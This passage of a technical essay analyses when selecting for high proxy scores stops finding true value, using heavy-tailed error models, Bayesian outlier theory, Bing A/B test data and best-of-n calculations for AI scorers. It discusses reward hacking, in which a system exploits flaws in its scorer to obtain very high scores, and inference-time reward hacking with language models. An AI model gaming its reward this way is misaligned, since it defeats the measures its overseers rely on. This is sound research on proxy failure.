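For a bounded V, the calibration curve under power-law error exceeds the mean by about (α + 1)·Var(V)/s at high scores, which is 1/s in this example. With a larger index, the curve still returns to the mean, but at higher scores. With index 30, a candidate who scores 100 still has a 0.58 probability of being right.

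### When a higher score is always better

The calibration curve can fall even if the error has a light tail. Gui and colleagues identify the exact condition that prevents this, which is that the error density is log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, so that ψ never decreases. The normal, Laplace and logistic densities are all log-concave. If the error density is log-concave, the calibration curve never falls, whatever the distribution of a bounded V. If it is not, the curve falls over some range of scores for some V.

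The case where the true value is either a or a higher value b shows why. Given the score s, the odds of b against a are the original odds multiplied by p(s − b)/p(s − a). The logarithm of this factor is the area under ψ between s − b and s − a. As the score rises, this interval moves right without changing width. If ψ never decreases, the area cannot shrink, so the odds of b never fall. If ψ decreases somewhere, one can choose a and b close enough together that the interval fits inside that stretch. As the score rises and the interval moves through the stretch, the area shrinks and the odds of b fall.

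When V has more than two possible values, the same comparison applies to every pair of them. With a log-concave error, a higher score never shifts the odds towards the lower value in any pair, so the mean of V given the score cannot fall. With a normal error of standard deviation σ, the slope of the curve is Var(V | U = s)/σ², so the curve is steepest at the scores that leave the true value most uncertain.

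A log-concave density has at most an exponential tail, so no heavy-tailed error meets the condition. Suppose V is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails of index 3. The probability that V = 1 peaks at 0.76 for a score of 2.3 and falls to 0.55 at a score of 20. A candidate who scored 2.3 is therefore a better choice than one who scored 20.

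An occasional unreliable rating can have the same effect without any heavy tail. Suppose the error is normal with standard deviation 1 for 99% of candidates and 10 for the other 1%. This mixture is light-tailed. With V again 0 or 1, the probability of V = 1 is 0.93 at a score of 3.5 but only 0.51 at a score of 6, because a score of 6 usually comes from the less precise ratings. The probability then rises again because the error has a normal tail, but it reaches only 0.73 at a score of 100 and 0.99 at 500. This rise makes no difference in practice, since even an imprecise rating would need an error about ten standard deviations from the mean to produce a score of 100.

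### Outliers in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians studied the same mathematics decades earlier, when they asked how to treat an observation far from what they expected. In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes an unknown quantity before the data arrive, and the posterior distribution describes it afterwards. If an observation is the unknown quantity plus an independent error, the quantity corresponds to V and the observation to U, so the posterior mean after observing s is E[V | U = s].

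*Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who noticed in 1961 that a conflicting observation can have too much influence on a model with light tails. Dennis Lindley suggested heavy-tailed distributions as a remedy in 1968. Dawid (1973) established conditions under which the posterior rejects an outlier that is far enough from the other information, and O'Hagan (1979) proposed alternative conditions that are easier to check. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on such conflicts.

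The blog post *Bayesian surprise* (2017) compares two extreme cases: a standard normal prior with Cauchy error, which has power-law tails with index 1, and a Cauchy prior with standard normal error. If the observation is 20, the posterior mean with the Cauchy error is about 0.1, so the observation hardly changes the estimate. With the normal error, it is about 19.9, so the observation overrides the prior.

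If the true value and the error are both standard normal and the observed score is 20, the posterior mean of the true value is 10, ten standard deviations from both the centre of the prior and the observation. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) describes such a result as an undesirable compromise because no source of information supports it. Heavy tails usually resolve the conflict in favour of the source with the lightest tails.

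A heavy-tailed error model discounts extreme observations, which helps a statistician guard against faulty data. When the goal is to select for high scores, the same discount means that the search finds little true value. If value and error are both normal, the estimate is a compromise between the two distributions. This looks like a defect in the analysis of outliers, but it allows selection to keep working.

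O'Hagan introduced the term "credence" in 1990 for the weight that a source of information keeps when sources conflict. A density that falls like |x|^(−c) for large |x| has credence c. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a credence of 4, and one with nine has a credence of 10. Andrade and O'Hagan assign infinite credence to densities that fall faster than any power, and classify them as light-tailed. These include the normal and also the lognormal, which is subexponential. Credence therefore cannot rank a lognormal error against a normal true value, although Theorem 5 applies to that pair.

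The outlier theory also shows that the effect of an extreme observation depends on whether the error is added or multiplied. Andrade and O'Hagan study an unknown quantity v that sets the scale of the data, so the observation is v multiplied by a random factor. If that factor has a power-law tail with index α, the posterior approaches a distribution proportional to the prior multiplied by v^α as the observation becomes more extreme. They call this a partial rejection of the outlier because the limit no longer depends on the outlier's size but still differs from the prior.

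Suppose the true value is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the score is the true value multiplied by a power-law factor with index 3. A very high score is then 2³, or eight, times as likely when the true value is 2 as when it is 1. A candidate with a very high score therefore has a probability of about 0.89 of having the higher true value, however large the score becomes.

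## When true value is heavy-tailed too

Theorem 5 requires errors to have a much heavier tail than true values, but some things people select for are heavy-tailed themselves. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. A very high score can then come from one huge true value (a value jump) or from one huge error (an error jump).

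### The odds of a value jump

If V and X are independent and both have power-law, lognormal or stretched exponential tails, two moderately large terms rarely add up to a very high score. At high thresholds t, therefore,

P(U > t) ≈ P(V > t) + P(X > t),

and the share of high scores that come from value jumps is about

P(V > t) / [P(V > t) + P(X > t)].

If V and X have the same distribution, a high score is equally likely to come from a large V or a large X, as a plot in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* illustrates. By symmetry, a candidate who scores 20 has an expected true value of 10, as in the earlier example with two normal distributions. With heavy tails, however, the candidate's true value is probably near 0 or near 20, and rarely near 10.

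### The same tail on a smaller scale

Suppose the error has a power-law tail with index 3, and the true value has the same distribution at half the scale. A true value above t is then as likely as an error above 2t. Doubling the level divides the tail probability by 2³ = 8, so error jumps are eight times as common as value jumps, and one in nine high scores comes from a value jump.

Expected true value still grows in proportion to the threshold. A power-law quantity with index 3 that exceeds t has a mean of about 1.5t. One ninth of the selected candidates have true values with this mean, so they contribute 1.5t/9, or t/6, to the overall average. The other eight ninths have ordinary true values, which add only a constant. For candidates who score exactly s, the expected true value is about s/9, because the one ninth with a value jump have true values near s.

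The same difference in scale has a different effect when the tails are not power laws. If the error has the tail function e^(−√x), a true value with half the scale has the tail function e^(−√(2x)). The odds that a score above t comes from a jump in true value rather than in error are then about e^(−0.41√t), which tends to zero as t grows.

The table compares three distributions, with the scale of true values always half that of errors. The formula gives the share of value jumps, and multiplying this share by the mean of true values above t gives their contribution to the average.

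| Error distribution | Value jumps, t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | Contribution to mean true value, t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, index 3 | 13% | 11% | 11% | 1.9 | 17 | 167 |
| Lognormal (its logarithm is standard normal) | 11% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Stretched exponential, exponent ½ | 21% | 1.6% | 0.0002% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.002 |

The figures for t = 10 are rough, since many scores at that level still combine a moderate true value with a moderate error.

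*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also considers true values with half the scale of the errors, and concludes that very strict selection yields no expected true value. This is correct for the stretched exponential but not for the Pareto distribution, where expected true value grows in proportion to the threshold.

The lognormal case lies in between. The odds of a value jump fall roughly like t^(−0.69), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, but the size of a value jump grows like t, so the contribution of value jumps grows even as they become rarer. That contribution would instead shrink to zero if the scale of the errors were more than e (about 2.7) times that of the true values.

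Real data may not show which of these distributions applies. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) finds that none of its measures of engagement with individual stories on an online platform clearly follows a power law. In its simulations, a lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution with index 3 produce similar curves over the whole range. A selector with such data could not tell whether the share of jumps that come from true value will stay constant or shrink at higher scores.

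### Different power-law indices

Now let the true value have index β and the error index α, with β above α, so that the error has the heavier tail. For simplicity, take P(V > t) = t^(−β) and P(X > t) = t^(−α) for t above 1. The odds of a value jump against an error jump are

t^(−β) / t^(−α) = t^(α−β).

Since β is larger than α, these odds tend to zero, and the share of value jumps falls at the same rate. If β is above 1, the mean of V given V > t is βt/(β − 1). Multiplying this mean by the share of value jumps gives their contribution to expected true value, which is approximately

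[β/(β − 1)] · t^(1+α−β).

The extra 1 in the exponent comes from the size of the jump. If β is less than α + 1, the exponent is positive and expected true value grows without limit, even though value jumps become vanishingly rare. If β equals α + 1, the contribution from value jumps approaches β/(β − 1). The contribution vanishes only if β exceeds α + 1, in which case expected true value returns to its level without selection.

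| Indices | Value jumps, t = 32 | Value jumps, t = 10,000 | Contribution to mean true value, t = 32 | Contribution, t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 2.5 | 15% | 1% | 8.0 | 165 |
| α = 2, β = 3 | 3% | 0.01% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| α = 2, β = 4 | 0.1% | 0.000001% | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Take α = 2 and β = 2.5. An error exceeds 32 about once in a thousand draws, and a true value does so about once in 5,800. Of twenty candidates who score above 32, about seventeen have a large error and an ordinary true value. The other three have true values that average 53, which raises the mean for all twenty to about 9. Without selection, the mean is 1.67. (The exact share of value jumps at this threshold is 13%, slightly below the table's figure, because ordinary true values help some errors over the threshold.)

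At a threshold of 10,000, 99 out of 100 selected candidates owe their high scores to an error jump. Someone who makes a single selection will almost certainly get an ordinary candidate, so the typical outcome matters more to them than the mean. The mean matters more to someone who adds up the results of thousands of selections, because a few enormous true values make the total very large.

This is why Theorem 5 requires t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) to tend to 0 for some p above 1. For power laws, this is t^(p+α−β), so a suitable p exists exactly when β is above α + 1. With p = 0, the condition would make value jumps rare but would not limit their contribution to the mean. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* notes that a slightly weaker condition than p > 1 is enough. With power-law errors, for example, expected true value still returns to its ordinary level if the tail of V is the tail of X divided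 by t·ln t.

### Heavy-tailed value with nearly normal error

If V has the heavier tail, V and X swap roles in Theorem 5. Very high scores then come from unusually large true values, and the expected error at those scores returns to its ordinary level. Tests of changes to websites are the best-documented example.

In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of a product to one random group of users and the existing version to another. The measured difference between the groups, U, is the sum of the change's true effect V and a sampling error X, which arises because the two groups differ by chance. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) ask how a company should divide its users among many such tests when V may be heavy-tailed, and apply their model to Microsoft's search engine Bing.

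*A/B Testing*, a 2018 draft by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, describes 1,466 Bing tests averaging 19 million users each. The main measure was the success rate, the proportion of queries where users found what they were looking for. Most changes hardly affected it. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%. The middle half of them spanned only 0.036%, while the middle half of a normal distribution with that standard deviation would span about 0.085%. The largest effect was 1.525%. No test had a standard error above 0.099%, so this effect was at least 15 standard errors from zero, much too far for normal sampling error to explain.

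To estimate the tail of V, Azevedo and colleagues assume that sampling errors are normal and that true effects follow a Student t distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal its tail index. They choose the parameter values that make the measured effects most probable. The estimated index is 1.15 for the success rate and between 0.84 and 1.32 for three other short-run measures. All four estimates imply infinite variance. For two measures of long-run engagement, the index is about 4. Such estimates depend on the assumed distribution, and only a few tests lie far out in the tail.

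*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a tail index of 1.309 to estimate true effects from measured ones. A company should adopt a change if its expected true effect exceeds the cost of adopting it. A cost equivalent to a 0.01% gain requires a measured effect of 2.39 standard errors, and a cost equivalent to 0.05% requires 3.61. A typical Bing test has a standard error of 0.0224%, so the calibration curve maps a measured effect of about 0.054% to an expected true effect of 0.01%, and one of about 0.081% to 0.05%.

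A third point follows from Tweedie's formula, which holds for any normal error with standard deviation σ:

E[V | U = s] = s + σ²·(d/ds) ln m(s),

where m is the density of the measured effects. If V has a power-law tail with index β, then m(s) falls like s^(−β−1) at high levels, and the expected true effect is about s − (β + 1)σ²/s. The correction therefore shrinks as the measured effect grows.

| Measured effect | Expected true effect, heavy-tailed V | Expected true effect, normal V with matching variance |
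|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 0.142% | 0.059% |

Under the heavy-tailed model, a measured effect of 0.054% is mostly luck, while one of 0.150% is almost entirely real. Between the first two rows, the expected true effect rises by 0.040 percentage points, and the measured effect by only 0.027. The expected true effect rises faster because the most likely explanation changes from an ordinary true effect with a lucky sample to a value jump.

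The normal model multiplies every measured effect by about 0.4, so its estimate is too high for the first result and too low for the third. In simulations with heavy-tailed true effects, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) finds that a correction based on a normal model can be less accurate than no correction.

### More candidates or better scores

Heavy-tailed true values also affect how accurate scores need to be. Azevedo and colleagues consider a company that adopts only changes with measured effects several standard errors above zero. With m users per test, the standard error is proportional to 1/√m, so the smallest true effect that the company reliably detects is too. If V has index β, the average gain from testing one idea is then proportional to

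m^((β−1)/2).

At β = 3, the gain from a test is proportional to its number of users. With a lighter tail, halving the number of users more than halves the gain, so a company with few users should concentrate them on a few ideas. With a heavier tail, the company should test many ideas on fewer users each. At β = 1.3, a test with a tenth of the users gives about 70% of the gain, because the largest effects are visible even in a small test. These results are approximations for small tests. In very large tests, extra users add little regardless of the tail, because they only help to decide about changes with almost no effect.

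A later draft of the study, quoted in the marketing newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*, reports that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains. It estimates that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise productivity by 17% if the additional ideas were as good as the existing ones.

A very high score indicates a real improvement at Bing but a glitch when it comes from the scorer that glitches once in a hundred times, so the two cases require opposite policies.

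### Which tail is heavier in practice

A heavy tail in the scores can come from either V or X, because P(U > t) is approximately the sum of their tails. Azevedo and colleagues can separate the two only because they treat the error distribution as known. They note that without this assumption, they would need more data or other restrictions to recover the distribution of V.

They also warn that technical faults cause many spurious A/B results. For example, if a test redirects only the users who see the new version, the extra loading time makes that version look worse. A few large faults could make normally distributed true effects look heavy-tailed. The researchers removed tests with missing data, mismatched group sizes or other signs of trouble, but the effect of a fault that left no such signs would still be counted as a true effect.

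Repeating a measurement can help distinguish a large true effect from a large error. Azevedo and colleagues describe a method by Coey and Cunningham, who randomly split each A/B test into two smaller tests and use the result of one to predict the result of the other. A large true effect should appear in both halves, while sampling errors are independent, so the method can estimate the calibration curve without assuming a distribution for V. A technical fault that affects both halves would still look like a true effect.

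Sampling error is also close to normal only if there are enough users, and how many is enough depends on the distribution of the metric. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared groups of 100 and 1,000 users by the number of videos they published, and found that the standard test statistic was not normally distributed. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (Wang and Burke, 2019) reports that the highest-spending customers strongly influence average spending, so one unusual customer can produce a large error in a test that measures it.

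Besides the evidence for heavy-tailed true effects at Bing, Azevedo and colleagues cite similar findings from Facebook and eBay. Smaller collections of tests are harder to interpret. In *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026), six of 61 A/B tests had noticeably larger positive effects than the rest. A flexible statistical model hardly reduced the four largest effects, but this is weak evidence for a heavy tail because a simple linear correction hardly reduced them either.

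In AI alignment, people disagree about whether error has a heavier tail than true value in the scores that a system is trained or selected to maximize. Some expect that it does by default. They argue that measures often stop tracking what people care about, and that most work only because people notice this and correct them. They also cite reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its scoring and often obtains very high scores. Others expect both tails to be extremely heavy and of similar weight. They think almost any outcome is then possible unless one knows how value and error are related.

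Reward hacking shows that very large errors exist and that a determined search can find them, but not how often they occur among independently drawn candidates, which is what the tail of X describes. Measures can also fail because errors depend on true value, even if both have light tails. Those who expect error and true value to have similar tails also have no measurements to support their view. Even if they are right, strict selection can still lose its benefit, because a difference of more than 1 between the tail indices is enough to remove it.

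The Bing study cannot settle the question for AI systems because its definition of error is too narrow. In the study, V is the true effect on the success rate, and X is only the sampling error. Microsoft's engineers consider long-run engagement more important than the success rate, but it is much harder to measure. If V were the effect on long-run engagement, a change that raised the success rate but not engagement would count as an error jump. The error in an AI system's scorer includes this kind of mismatch, and averaging over more users does not reduce it.

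People who expect errors to have the heavier tail allow that errors may be smaller than true values if the scoring model is as capable as the system it scores and its developers keep updating it with new data. Which tail is heavier would then depend on how well the scorer keeps up with the system.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves open whether the value of AI-written research plans is heavy-tailed, and recommends making the errors in ratings of those plans light-tailed to be safe. Theorem 6 supports this advice for independent errors with a steep enough tail, because it holds whether V's tail is light or heavy.

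## How few candidates are enough

Theorem 5 assumes a fixed threshold. In best-of-n, the runner-up's score acts as the threshold, and it rises as n grows. The results for very high thresholds therefore also hold for the best of very many candidates, but they don't show how many candidates are needed.

### The winner's expected true value

Let a candidate's rank u be the proportion of all possible candidates who score lower, so that the top 1% have ranks above 0.99. Plotting the calibration curve against rank instead of score gives Q(u), the expected true value of a candidate at rank u.

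A candidate at rank u beats one rival with probability u, and all n − 1 rivals with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates may be the winner, so the winner's rank has the density n·u^(n−1). The winner's expected true value is therefore

W_n = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

Gui and colleagues take this formula from earlier work, including *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The formula is a weighted average of the calibration curve. With one candidate, every rank has the same weight, but with 100, the weight is 100 at the very top and practically zero at the median. For large n, the winner usually comes from the top 1/n of the score distribution, and about 95% of the time from the top 3/n. A choice among 100 candidates thus depends mostly on the calibration curve in the top 3% of scores, and a choice among 10,000 depends mostly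 on the curve in the top 0.03%.

The formula uses only the order of the scores. Taking the logarithm of every score can turn a power-law tail into an exponential one, but the same candidate still wins. A light tail in the scores therefore doesn't prove that the highest scores reflect true value.

The true values of K scored candidates are enough to estimate W_n for every n up to K without further sampling. If the candidates are ranked from lowest score (position 1) to highest (position K), the candidate at position j has the highest score in a random draw of n candidates with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the average of the true values, weighted by these probabilities.

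### What one more candidate adds

An extra candidate changes the result only by beating the current winner. The probability that the current winner ranks below u and the newcomer above it is uⁿ(1 − u). Gui and colleagues show that

W_(n+1) − W_n = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

which adds up every small rise and fall of Q, weighted by the probability that the newcomer's lead spans it. This weight is greatest at u = n/(n + 1). A fall in the calibration curve at rank 0.99 therefore has the most influence on the step from 99 to 100 candidates.

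If Q never falls, adding candidates never lowers W_n. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, W_n also has at most one peak, because each extra candidate shifts weight towards the part where Q falls. A selector can then stop as soon as one more candidate no longer helps. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that W_n never has more turning points than Q.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that W_n has at most one turning point for any bounded true value. This cannot be right. Suppose that candidates with ranks between 0.5 and 0.99 are good, as are those above 0.9999, and that all others are bad. Then

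W_n = 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

The probability of a good winner rises to 93% at n = 6, falls below 6% at about n = 465, and then climbs to almost 100% at n = 100,000. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only if the calibration curve has a single peak.

With a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by setting the derivative of W_n to zero:

∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

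The factor 1 + n ln u is positive in roughly the top 1/n of ranks and negative below. At the best n, shifting more weight to that top group no longer raises the expected true value. Solving the equation requires a sample of candidates with known true values.

### How fast the advantage shrinks

Suppose that V is bounded and that an independent error has a power-law tail with index α. Under mild conditions on the error density, Gui and colleagues show that the winner's advantage over a random candidate is approximately

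W_n − E[V] ≈ (α + 1)·Γ(1 + 1/α)·Var(V) / t_n

for large n, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Huge scores are about as common as huge errors here, so t_n can be the 1-in-n level of either the scores or the errors.

Apart from the gamma factor, this is how far the calibration curve is above the mean at a score of t_n. The factor (α + 1)/t_n measures how strongly a score of that size favours better candidates.

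This slight preference raises the mean in proportion to Var(V), because selection achieves little if candidates hardly differ.

The gamma factor arises because the winning score varies around t_n. The fraction of all possible candidates who would outscore the winner is about E/n, where E is an exponential variable with mean 1. The winning score is then about t_n·E^(−1/α), and averaging its reciprocal gives Γ(1 + 1/α)/t_n. When α is at least 1, the gamma factor lies between 0.88 and 1, so it has little effect.

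How few candidates are enough depends mostly on how fast t_n grows. For a power law with tail index α, t_n is proportional to n^(1/α), so halving the winner's advantage takes 2^α times as many candidates. That is twice as many for α = 1, eight times as many for α = 3, and about a thousand times as many for α = 10, so selection loses its benefit sooner when the tail is heavier.

With exponential error tails, W_n levels off very quickly. If answers are right or wrong with even odds and the error follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, the probability that the winner is right is within 0.03 percentage points of its 73% limit at 20 candidates. Adding more candidates does no harm but brings almost no further improvement.

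With normal errors, adding candidates keeps improving the result, but the number needed for each further improvement rises rapidly. For right-or-wrong answers, the probability of a wrong winner falls roughly like e^(−√(2 ln n)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the error, which is slower than any power of n. Yano and colleagues contrast this with a perfect selector, whose probability of failure falls exponentially in n. If half of all answers are right, a perfect selector with ten candidates fails only when all ten are wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

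### Two scorers with the same error variance

Suppose again that V is 0 or 1 with even odds. One scorer's error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a tail index and a variance of 3. Another scorer's error is normal with the same variance. The table gives the probability that the winner is good.

| Candidates (n) | Student t error, 3 degrees of freedom | Normal error, same variance |
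|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 58% |
| 11 | 73% | 72% |
| 100 | 66% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 91% |

The Student scorer is better when there are few candidates because most of its errors are smaller. It ranks a good candidate above a bad one 71% of the time, compared with 66% for the normal scorer. Yano and colleagues show that, for right-or-wrong answers, choosing from two candidates improves on taking one if and only if this percentage is above 50%. For very large n, the outcome depends instead on the upper tails of the good and bad candidates' scores.

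A developer who compared the two scorers on pairs, or in a trial with ten candidates, would prefer the Student scorer. But with 100 candidates, it would do about 16 percentage points worse than the other scorer.

For the Student scorer, the formula for the winner's advantage reduces to 0.893/t_n, where t_n is the 1-in-n error. This error is 4.54 for n = 100, 10.2 for n = 1,000 and 22.2 for n = 10,000, so the formula predicts probabilities of 70%, 59% and 54%. It overstates the advantage somewhat at 100 candidates but is almost exact at 10,000.

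### The best number of candidates

Gui and colleagues compute the best n for the same right-or-wrong answers with Student t errors. The best n is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three, and between 22 and 24 for five. These values hold both for errors of the original size and for errors three times as large.

The best n depends so little on the size of the errors because of where the calibration curve peaks. For a Student t error with d degrees of freedom and scale σ, the slope ψ of the negative log-density peaks at an error of σ√d. If σ√d is large compared with the range of true values, the calibration curve also peaks near a score of σ√d. Larger errors raise this score, but they spread out all the scores in proportion, so the fraction of scores above the peak hardly changes.

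That fraction is about 1 in 4 for one degree of freedom, 1 in 11 for three and 1 in 26 for five. Since the highest of n scores falls roughly in the top 1/n, the best n should be close to 4, 11 and 26, which agrees fairly well with the computed values.

The size of the errors mainly affects how much selection can achieve. With three degrees of freedom, a candidate at the peak of the calibration curve is good 76% of the time when σ = 1, but less than 60% of the time when σ = 3. The best number of candidates is still about eleven.

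### Simulations with up to 512 candidates

Gui and colleagues also tested the theory by simulation. In their main series, they drew true values uniformly from a bounded range with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then added normal errors, Laplace errors, or Student t errors with between 2.5 and 30 degrees of freedom. They scaled the errors to give correlations between true value and score of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a decline only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

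Errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations, and errors with 10 were borderline. Normal errors never produced a decline. Laplace errors showed no clear decline, although their simulated curves sometimes peaked before 512 by chance.

A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, W_n peaked at 12 candidates for a correlation of 0.5 and at 32 for a correlation of 0.95. Between the peak and n = 512, the winner's true value fell by 0.50 standard deviations at the lower correlation and by 0.30 at the higher one. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, W_n peaked at 128 candidates and the fall was only 0.02.

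Errors with 30 degrees of freedom showed no decline, even though they have a power-law tail and selection must, in theory, eventually lose its benefit. The factor n^(−1/α) explains the delay. At n = 512 it is still 0.81 for α = 30, but only 0.08 for α = 2.5. The estimate based on σ√d suggests a turning point near 330,000 candidates when the errors are large, and later when they are small. With 512 candidates, nobody could tell this error from a normal one by its effect on the winner.

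The distribution of true values also affected how often a decline appeared. With independent errors, 24 of the 48 combinations in the main series showed one, compared with 28 when true values could only be right or wrong and 17 when they followed a normal distribution. A normal distribution has no upper bound, so a high score can reflect an unusually large true value, which postpones the decline.

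### Rare faults stay hidden

A scorer may also have a common source of light-tailed error and a rare fault that can cause much larger errors. As with the one-in-a-hundred glitch, a fault that affects a fraction δ of candidates has little influence while n is far below 1/δ, because probably none of the n candidates has it. But if the fault's errors have a power-law tail, they eventually account for almost all the highest scores as n grows, even if the fault affects only one candidate in a billion.

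Suppose the normal scorer in the earlier comparison also has a glitch. Once in 100,000 candidates, it gives a huge score unrelated to true value.

| Candidates (n) | Good winner, no glitches | Good winner, one glitch per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50% |

At 1,000 candidates, the glitch lowers the success rate by less than half a percentage point. In a test that picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 questions, the success rate would have a standard error of about one point, so the drop would be too small to detect. But the test's million scores would include about ten glitches, which a tester could find by looking at the most extreme scores instead of only counting how many of the selected answers were right.

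Testing a scorer with more candidates can reveal rarer faults, but even rarer ones may remain. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any scorer, any tested number of candidates K and any margin of error, another scorer gives the same results within that margin up to K but eventually does no better than chance as the number of candidates grows. The two scorers' calibration curves differ only in a top fraction of scores too small to affect a choice among K candidates. Gui and colleagues advise selectors never to extrapolate rising results beyond the number of candidates tested.

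Extrapolation requires an assumption about the tail. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, predict the average highest score among n answers from a much smaller sample. They assume that the upper tail of the scores is normal, and support this with 5,000 scores for each of two partly written answers to a competition mathematics problem. Under that assumption, the prediction error grows only like √(ln n). But a one-in-100,000 glitch would be absent from 95% of samples of 5,000 scores. The method also predicts only the proxy score, so even a perfect prediction would leave the winning answer's true value unknown.

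A more common fault appears at ordinary numbers of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and built a score that matched true value except at the top, where higher scores meant lower true value. As n increased, the winner's true value first rose and then collapsed. They also tested a softer rule that picks a candidate at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. When only the top 5% of scores were wrong, a well-tuned version obtained about 10% more true value than best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates. With 50 candidates, the highest score comes from the faulty top 5% in 92% of cases.

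### Mostly error, getting worse, or no better than chance

The winner's score may be mostly error, extra candidates may lower the winner's expected true value, or the winner may be no better than a random draw. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

With 10,000 candidates, the normal scorer typically gives the winner a score of about 7. True value contributes at most 1, so more than 85% of the score is error. Yet 91% of winners are good, and adding more candidates would raise that share. Any candidate needs a large error to win, but a good one needs slightly less, and with a normal tail the smaller error is much more likely.

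Conversely, adding candidates can do harm even when the winner usually has no error. The scorer that glitches once in a hundred times works best with 23 candidates, but with up to 68, it is still more likely than not that none has a glitch. Between 23 and 68 candidates, the best one usually wins, but each extra candidate still lowers the winner's average true value.

With 100 candidates, the Student scorer's winning score is mostly error, and each extra candidate lowers the winner's expected true value. The winner is still good 66% of the time, well above chance. It would take about 650,000 candidates to bring that below 51%, so few actual selections with this scorer would approach the limit where the winner is no better than a random pick.

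### Whether a small search is safe

A common argument holds that a small search cannot do much harm because it never reaches the extremes where a score breaks down. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n as suitable only for a small amount of optimization. OpenAI measures optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n with continuous scores it is

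ln n − (n − 1)/n,

in units called nats. It takes about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically train a model to about that divergence before the true objective began to fall.

One version of the argument is sound. The winner is one of the n candidates, so the probability that it falls in any given class of answers is at most n times the probability for a single candidate. If one answer in a billion is disastrous, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 selects a disastrous answer with probability at most one in ten million. This bound holds for any scorer, even one that always ranks disastrous answers highest. But it limits only the risk per choice, so a system that makes ten million such choices could still select one disastrous answer on average.

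Contrary to the argument, a small search can go past its best point. For the Student scorer, the best number of candidates is 11, which gives a divergence of only 1.5 nats, and 100 candidates give 3.6. The divergence depends only on n, so it is the same whether a scorer improves with every candidate or has begun to decline. The scores that cause the decline are not rare, since the calibration curve turns at about the top eleventh.

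A small search loses only a limited amount in this way as long as errors are independent of true value. Between 11 and 100 candidates, the Student scorer's success rate falls by 7 percentage points, and it never drops below the 50% of a random draw. The selector wastes computation and loses part of the benefit.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) accepts that limiting optimization keeps the risk under control, but argues that nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point is. The results on rare faults support this for searches larger than any tested, but the claim is too strong within the tested range. A sample of candidates with known true values gives an estimate of W_n for every n up to the sample size, which shows whether W_n starts to decline within that range. *Goodheart's Law Example* quotes an early case in which researchers tested a verifier, a model that judges solutions to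 mathematics problems. Its choices improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, so a trial with 100 would have shown only improvement.

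## Scores that are summed, averaged or capped

Many scores combine several judgements. A teacher with a marking scheme adds up points for separate requirements, a process reward model rates each step of a solution, and a panel of judges averages its members' ratings. The error in such a score is itself a sum of m parts:

X = X₁ + … + X_m.

The proof for two terms extends to any fixed number of parts, so an extremely large error still comes from one of them. But with many parts, a moderately large error can also build up from small deviations in the same direction.

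### Many small errors or one large one

Suppose that the parts are independent and follow the same distribution, with mean 0, variance 1 and a power-law upper tail T(x) with index α above 2. The total then has a standard deviation of √m. If the lower tail is not too heavy, a formula that S. V. Nagaev published in 1979 gives, for large m and any x above √m,

P(X > x) ≈ [1 − Φ(x/√m)] + m·T(x).

The central limit theorem gives the first term, which is the probability that many small errors add up to more than x. The second term is the probability that one of the m parts exceeds x on its own.

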